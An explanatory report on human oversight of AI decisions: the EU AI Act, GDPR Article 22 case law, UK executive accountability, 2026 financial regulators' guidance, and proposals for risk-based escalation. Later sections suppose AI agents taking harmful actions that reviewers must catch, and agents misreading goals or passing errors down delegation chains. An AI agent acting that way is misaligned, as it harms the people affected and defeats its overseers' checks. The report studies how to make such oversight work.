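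A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, which identifies people by, for example, comparing a face on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose each person would catch 80% of false matches when working alone. If they work independently, 4% of false matches get past both. If the second person sees the first one's answer and accepts it without checking half the time, 12% get past both. According to the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, one of the two may be the person operating the system. The article itself does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer.

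The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is treated as disproportionate under EU or national law. In those fields, someone can lose their liberty or their right to stay in a country because of a false match. Police who use such a system to search recorded footage for a suspect still may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on its output.

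None of these duties applies yet. An amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed them in July 2026, just before the first were due to start on 2 August. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Omnibus did not change the Act's core obligations, but it softened a general duty on AI literacy, so that organisations need only support their staff in learning about AI instead of ensuring that they know enough.

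### Whether the overseer is liable

The Act does not make the individual overseer personally liable, though many people think it does. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who the person in the loop is. That is fair, because the deployer chooses that person, but the Act is clear about who has the legal duty. Article 14 sets requirements for the system that the provider must meet, and Article 26 binds the deployer, who must equip the overseer for the job. Neither article gives the overseer a separate duty. As adopted in 2024, the Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for providers and deployers who breach these duties, but none for an employee who oversees badly.

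People who work for themselves are an exception. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* quotes the Act's definition of a deployer, which includes a "natural or legal person" using an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. A self-employed recruiter who ranks candidates with a high-risk system is therefore the deployer and probably the overseer too. The recruiter can also decide to stop using the system, which an employee usually cannot.

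Under other laws, employers can still discipline employees, professional bodies can investigate them, and prosecutors can charge them, as they did the operator of Uber's test car without any AI Act. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the person overseeing it followed the instructions. The employer can blame a reviewer who ignored them, but a reviewer who never received any training can cite Article 26.

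A mistaken belief in personal liability can also change behaviour. An overseer who thinks they could be fined €15 million for a wrong override has a strong reason to agree with the machine if agreeing looks safer. Employers could easily remove that fear by explaining who could actually be fined.

The supplier may be separately liable. A revised EU directive on product liability, due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software even if they were not careless. It covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone who was merely refused a loan.

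### Adding a person to get around Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

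Article 22 limits how far an organisation can remove human sign-off. Danaher would let a system allocate a hospital's last intensive care bed by a rule agreed in advance, without a doctor's sign-off. Because the system uses health data, an EU hospital would need either a law that allowed this or the patients' explicit consent.

An organisation can also use the word "solely" to avoid Article 22. If an employee signs each decision, it can argue that the decision is no longer fully automated and the article does not apply. A nominal reviewer is much cheaper than a real appeals process. The person affected could then be worse off, with a decision that an employee signed without considering it and no right under Article 22 to contest it.

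In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's claim that staff had reviewed its decisions to deactivate drivers it suspected of fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic.

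It can be hard to prove that a human reviewer affects a decision. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a system could ask a person questions and ignore the answers, or ask a series of pointless questions. They criticise Article 22 and Article 14 for taking too simple a view of human involvement.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the route further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA about their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the details secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

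The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to applicants whose scores were too low. The judges worried that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the duty to explain the score would fall on the bank, which did not understand it, rather than on the agency that did.

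A loan officer's signature therefore no longer protects the agency, unless the officer actually weighs other factors. This puts the duty on the organisation that can change the score. The judgment leaves open how much reliance is too much. If officers depart from the score in 2% of cases, they probably draw strongly on it, but a rate of 20% would be harder to judge. If a bank calculates its own scores, the dispute is likely to be about whether its reviewers are really involved in the decisions.

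A later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), strengthened the duty to explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court said the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has since put the main test into the statute itself. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement".

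### Executives who answer for a business area

The UK Parliament created the Senior Managers regime after the financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold bank executives responsible because decisions had passed through so many committees. The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they must prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job.

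At the invented bank, the head of lending would answer for the 200 wrong refusals if they broke a rule and the bank had no sensible way of detecting them. This would be true whether a reviewer or an AI made the decisions. In the earlier model's terms, *d* is 1 for this executive, because handing decisions to a machine removes none of the blame. The regime therefore gives executives no reason to automate to escape blame, though they may still do it to save money or reduce errors.

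The executive can also change the system, at least by restricting or suspending it, but may not know enough to do so. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many of them could not use their accounts properly. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its supplier adequately, and that he had accepted the supplier's assurances that it was ready without enough checking. This was close to signing something without reading it, and an executive who buys an AI system could make the same mistake.

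Such fines have been rare, so executives may not expect one. The "reasonable steps" test may also shift the burden back to staff, who have to meet personal conduct rules too, including a duty to act with skill and care. An executive can show that they took care by requiring more sign-offs from them. The bank could then have an accountable executive and still have 20 reviewers with too little time.

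Britain has no separate rules for AI in finance. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not intend to write any, and expects firms to be able to show how their AI governance works in practice. The FCA's chief executive said in a 2026 speech, quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, that accountability for regulated activities and outcomes "must remain clear".

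### What financial regulators said in 2026

During 2026, regulators became more openly doubtful that human approval could control AI agents. At roundtables in February, firms told the Bank of England (2026) that agents challenged the whole idea of a human in the loop. That same month, members warned in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) that keeping a person in the loop might become increasingly strained. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that, by May, executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, were suggesting that retaining overall accountability mattered more.

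Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, was blunter in June, when she said that relying on a person to approve everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Part of her concern was how fast AI was improving. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) estimated that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024, and thought progress might now be faster still.

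Earlier that month, the Financial Stability Board had published draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It describes oversight as meaningful if people have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The AI Act's articles on oversight cover ability and authority but not incentive. This omission is serious because a trained reviewer with full authority may still find it safer or easier to agree with the AI.

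The draft suggests that firms reward reviewers for the quality of their oversight, record when they override the AI, and investigate those who always approve its recommendations. At the invented bank, a monthly count of overrides by type of income might reveal the misread wages and would give the executive information that no single reviewer has. The FSB also suggests that the people who monitor a system should not be those who designed it.

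The draft lists several forms of oversight, from approving every decision to setting limits for a largely autonomous system. Its example of approving every decision is a health insurance claim, but such approval can be cursory, as in Cigna's 1.2-second reviews. For agents that move money, the draft suggests that one or two people approve transactions above a certain value. It says firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring.

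The FSB's final guidance, issued in October, called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Dropping it was probably wise, since nobody can discipline an agent and the label might make it easier to blame one.

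The FSB's guidance is not binding, and its June draft called the practices a menu firms could choose from. National regulators would have to turn it into rules. Still, regulators fairly consistently want people to approve the riskiest actions and executives to answer for the rest. This suits the speed of AI agents, but it will work only if somebody chooses the triggers for human approval well and answers for that choice.

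### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made a more basic criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, as Article 22 does. Others require that a person be able to override the machine, or that the person's involvement be meaningful.

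Green argues that all of these rules assume people can oversee algorithms well, when most of the evidence suggests they do it badly. They follow wrong recommendations, override right ones, and do not reliably improve when the system provides explanations. If so, an oversight rule fails to help and also does harm, because it reassures the public that a flawed system is safe, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt one. When something goes wrong, front-line staff act as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame instead of the agency that chose the system or the company that sold it.

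His alternative is to make institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. In a welfare office, for example, managers would have to test whether caseworkers notice the system's mistakes before relying on them as a check. If the caseworkers didn't, the managers would have to redesign the process or do without the algorithm.

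Much of the evidence from bail courts and clinics supports Green's premise, although a minority of judges did outperform the algorithm. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found broader success at an American child welfare hotline, where a technical fault had caused the risk tool to show some wrong scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had information from the call and from case records.

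That result counts against any claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it fits Green's proposal quite well, because an agency could use evidence like this to justify its oversight. According to work by Sterz and others, cited by Chiodo and colleagues, effective oversight requires an overseer who understands the system, has the self-control to act on their own judgement, has the power to intervene and shares the aims of the oversight. The call workers may have met these conditions better than a doctor at Cigna did.

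Another reply is that there are reasons to involve a person besides correcting errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes other roles, such as giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing a process down and taking over in an emergency. A family that has lost the last hospital bed may want to hear from a doctor even if the doctor could not have improved the decision. This is a good argument for having someone explain the decision, but a weaker one for a signature, since a person can explain a decision without having approved it.

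A third possibility is to keep the oversight rules but test whether they work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works in high-risk uses. A checklist could confirm that the invented bank trained its reviewers and gave them an override button. In an experiment, testers could add 50 files with misread wages to the reviewers' queue and count how many they caught. If the reviewers caught only five, their oversight would have failed even though the bank met every item on the checklist.

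The justification Green proposes can also become a formality, especially if the agency writes it after deciding to buy the system. The agency would have to repeat its tests, because an approval based on last year's accuracy would not protect anyone from a faulty update. Requiring public approval could also delay systems that are better than the overworked officials they assist. Green wrote about governments, so the proposal does not directly cover private banks or insurers.

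The AI Act requires public bodies and some private firms, including lenders that score individuals' creditworthiness, to assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe their human oversight before using certain high-risk systems. They must notify the regulator of the results, but they do not need the public's approval or proof that their overseers can catch mistakes. Even so, the duty falls on an organisation that can still decide not to use the system, when changing course is easiest.

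### More friction where mistakes cost more

An organisation that has adopted a system still has to decide which actions need a person. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a framework for handing tasks to AI agents and for agents that pass tasks to each other or to people. They argue that the level of oversight should depend on features of the task, such as how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result and whether anyone can undo it. For example, drafting an email needs less control than sending it, and flagging a database entry needs less than deleting the database.

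They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. An AI agent has such a zone if it complies with any request that its safety training does not rule out. When agents delegate to one another in a chain, a small misunderstanding can pass all the way down because no agent questions it. The researchers therefore want "dynamic cognitive friction", which means that an agent should stop and challenge a technically permitted request, or ask a human to verify it, when the context makes it doubtful.

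Requiring approval for every action slows the agent and leaves the reviewer little time for each one. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, five of them harmful, and a reviewer has 200 minutes. Reviewing every action allows 12 seconds for each. If the reviewer catches 15% of the harmful actions at that speed, about the rate among Anthropic's paid testers, they stop fewer than one a day on average. If the agent escalates only 20 actions, the reviewer has ten minutes for each. Suppose they then catch three-quarters of the harmful actions they see. Escalation stops more harmful actions than reviewing everything as long as those 20 include more than one of the five.

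The researchers also ask how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error, and compare this to the number of employees a manager can supervise. The answer depends on the task, and they give no figure. They warn that a large gap in ability or status can stop a subordinate from speaking up. They apply this to AI agents that are reluctant to challenge an instruction, but it could also affect a junior reviewer facing a system with a far better record than their own.

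Their proposal is an untested framework, and it depends on the agent recognising a doubtful case. At the invented bank, the system would not detect that it was misreading wages, so it would not flag the affected applications as doubtful. Each refusal would also seem low-risk, since the applicant could apply again. Risk-based triggers might therefore let all 200 wrong refusals through without human review. Only someone who compared refusal rates across groups of applicants would be likely to notice the error, so the bank needs an executive who monitors those rates and will have to explain them.
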